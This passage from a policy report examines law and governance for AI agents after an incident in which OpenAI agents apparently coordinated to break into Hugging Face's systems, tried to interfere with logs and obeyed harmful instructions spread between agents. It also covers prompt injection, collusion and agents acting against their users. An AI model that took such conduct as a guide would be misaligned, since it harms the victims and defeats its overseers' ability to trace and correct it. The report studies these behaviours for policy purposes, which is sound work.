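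The outcome could depend on what OpenAI knew. Section 1714.46 prevents the company from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only about a week after the trouble began. The section also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's, so Hugging Face would probably have a stronger claim. There seems to be no ruling yet, and LASST wants a court order against further intrusions, not money, so the case may not establish what a victim can recover.

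A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks the day after LASST filed its suit. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought negligence, product liability and laws against deceptive practices might already apply. But he expected many confusing rulings, and warned that criminal laws traditionally require proof of what a person intended. He asked Congress to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless, for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". He wants product liability standards for AI developers, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

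Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what a developer knew or should have done. But Ohm's version would not help the laptop's buyer, and it might not have helped Hugging Face unless a court counted its servers as critical infrastructure.

### What is law, and what is advice?

The EU AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027 or later. An agent that buys a used laptop would not count as high-risk. The Act also requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but it does not require them to tell other agents.

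Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before using it, make specific people accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Most of these measures concern what an organisation does with its own agents.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents. It then started an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents. One reply, *Agent Security RFI* from the Center for a New American Security, warns that agent networks may include outside agents that the user doesn't control, and that one compromised agent can pass hostile text to another or leave it in shared memory. Another, the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption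 Through Improved Security*, calls for standards for both developers and institutions that use agents. NIST does not seem to have finished a standard for agents, and its standards are normally voluntary.

The security nonprofit OWASP comes closest to covering contact between agents. Its list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, includes insecure communication between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. A company can use the list to check its own system, but following it is voluntary.

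| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover agents of different operators? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with some duties starting later | Not specifically |
| California's section 1714.46 | Binding | Yes, but it only removes one defence |
| CMA guidance | Advice on binding consumer law | Only where a business deals with consumers |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Mainly covers an organisation's own agents |
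| NIST's agent standards | In preparation | Under discussion |
| OWASP's list | Voluntary | Yes, as a security risk |
| US federal bills | Proposals | Mostly not |

### The bills in Congress

None of the federal bills on rogue agents seems to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

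The Stop Rogue AI Act is the bill most relevant to agent networks. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that its two sponsors had introduced it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. The standards would cover checking what agents do, and keeping logs that nobody can alter and an up-to-date list of all agents. They would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The logs and lists would help a company trace what its own agents had told a stranger's agent, but they would not create any duty towards the stranger.

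The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down or slow their models and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to news coverage reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. It would apply only to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would cover OpenAI, but not a person running OpenClaw at home or a start-up like Moltbook. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the bill on 23 July. But Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so they did not write it in response to the attack.

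Other proposals would regulate developers or the companies that sell agents:

- Six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by government-accredited auditors, according to another report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.
- Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, as Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes.
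- Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Axios reports that Warner had introduced the bill, while Forkast calls it a draft and describes it as focusing on fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in a client's interest.

An agent with a fiduciary duty would have to serve its own client faithfully, but it would have no reason to treat the agent on the other side fairly unless the law also required honesty towards strangers.

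### Who finds out what happened?

Lawmakers don't know how common agent incidents are. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that many of them may never become public. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documents 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Developers supplied much of the information voluntarily.

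The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives such developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But most of its definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the law probably would not have required a report on the July attack. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers to report safety incidents more generally, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

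These duties fall on developers, who may never learn that one customer's agent has cheated another's. The usual division between safety and security also works poorly for agent networks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, excludes cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it acknowledges that safety and security incidents can be related. If a hostile message led an agent to leak its operator's files to other agents, both the outsider's attack and the agent's poor judgement would be to blame. A reporting system that separated safety from security could record only one of these causes.

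On 28 July 2026, METR set out how independent researchers could investigate the worst incidents, as summarised in The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Investigators would establish which models were involved, how their reasoning developed, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the models would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

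The investigation of the July attack fell far short of that. Wijk and colleagues had little time and a narrow list of questions, and they couldn't run the internal research model behind most of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

A later assessment shows another limit of voluntary access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed of research, not an incident, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal. Anthropic's stated reason, protecting information that could help competitors, is legitimate. But readers can't check conclusions without the evidence for them, while a court or regulator with the power to demand documents could.

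Victims can have trouble investigating too. Forkast reported that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use open-weight models instead. Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate that the July agents had tried to interfere with logs.

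### Should rules govern each agent or the whole group?

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making each agent behave well is not enough. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on catch all the fish. If those ten face no consequences, fewer boats will turn back next time. Human captains risk fines and damage to their reputations, but agents from different companies have hardly any shared rules or means of enforcing them. Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential and that more safe agents probably make the whole network safer, but they want equal effort to go into the conditions under which agents interact.

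*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, supports this view in more detail. It divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same result but get in each other's way, as some of Wikipedia's bots did. They conflict when their goals clash, and collude when they cooperate against somebody else's interests. A test of a single agent could easily miss all three.

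Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed supervised markets for agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend controlling the boundary between such a market and the human economy, so that a crash inside it would not spread directly to people's savings. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by some of the same researchers, adds records that outsiders can audit, reputations for agents, and human oversight. A supervised market could refund the laptop's buyer and suspend the seller's agent without a lawsuit. But operators could move their agents to a cheaper, unsupervised market unless the law or the better protection kept them in. An agent that can get a rival suspended by reporting it also has a reason to make false reports.

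The argument against focusing on groups of agents is that people and ordinary security failures have caused most of the documented harm. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes an exposed database, weak identity checks and a single actor behind most of the prompt injections researchers had observed on the forum. On ClawHub, one campaign seemed to be behind nearly all the malicious skills Koi initially found. Laws against fraud and computer crime already cover stealing passwords with a fake skill, and police can pursue the thief without a new theory of how agents behave in groups. Tran still concludes that contact between agents is a risk of its own, because one person can now steer many other people's agents at once.

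The July attack supports Bariach and Law less than it first appears to. No person ordered it and the agents organised themselves, but this was not a case of a few bad agents outcompeting well-behaved ones. More than 90% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined quickly joined in, roughly the reverse of the fishing boats. Better training of individual agents might therefore have prevented much of the attack. In OpenAI's later test with a simulated message board, GPT-6 Astra never followed the harmful instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol often obeyed. All the July agents also belonged to one company, so the victim knew whom to blame once OpenAI had identified them.

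The 2010 flash crash better supports Bariach and Law. The high-frequency traders behaved much as usual, yet together they made the fall worse, and suing any one of them would not have prevented the next crash. Regulators responded with a rule that covered all the exchanges. No publicly known accident among different operators' AI agents has been comparable so far. For now, existing law can deal with most of the proven harm if someone enforces it, while the case for group rules rests mainly on older trading programs and simulations. But group rules would take time to agree on, and a serious accident could happen in much less than the flash crash's 36 minutes.
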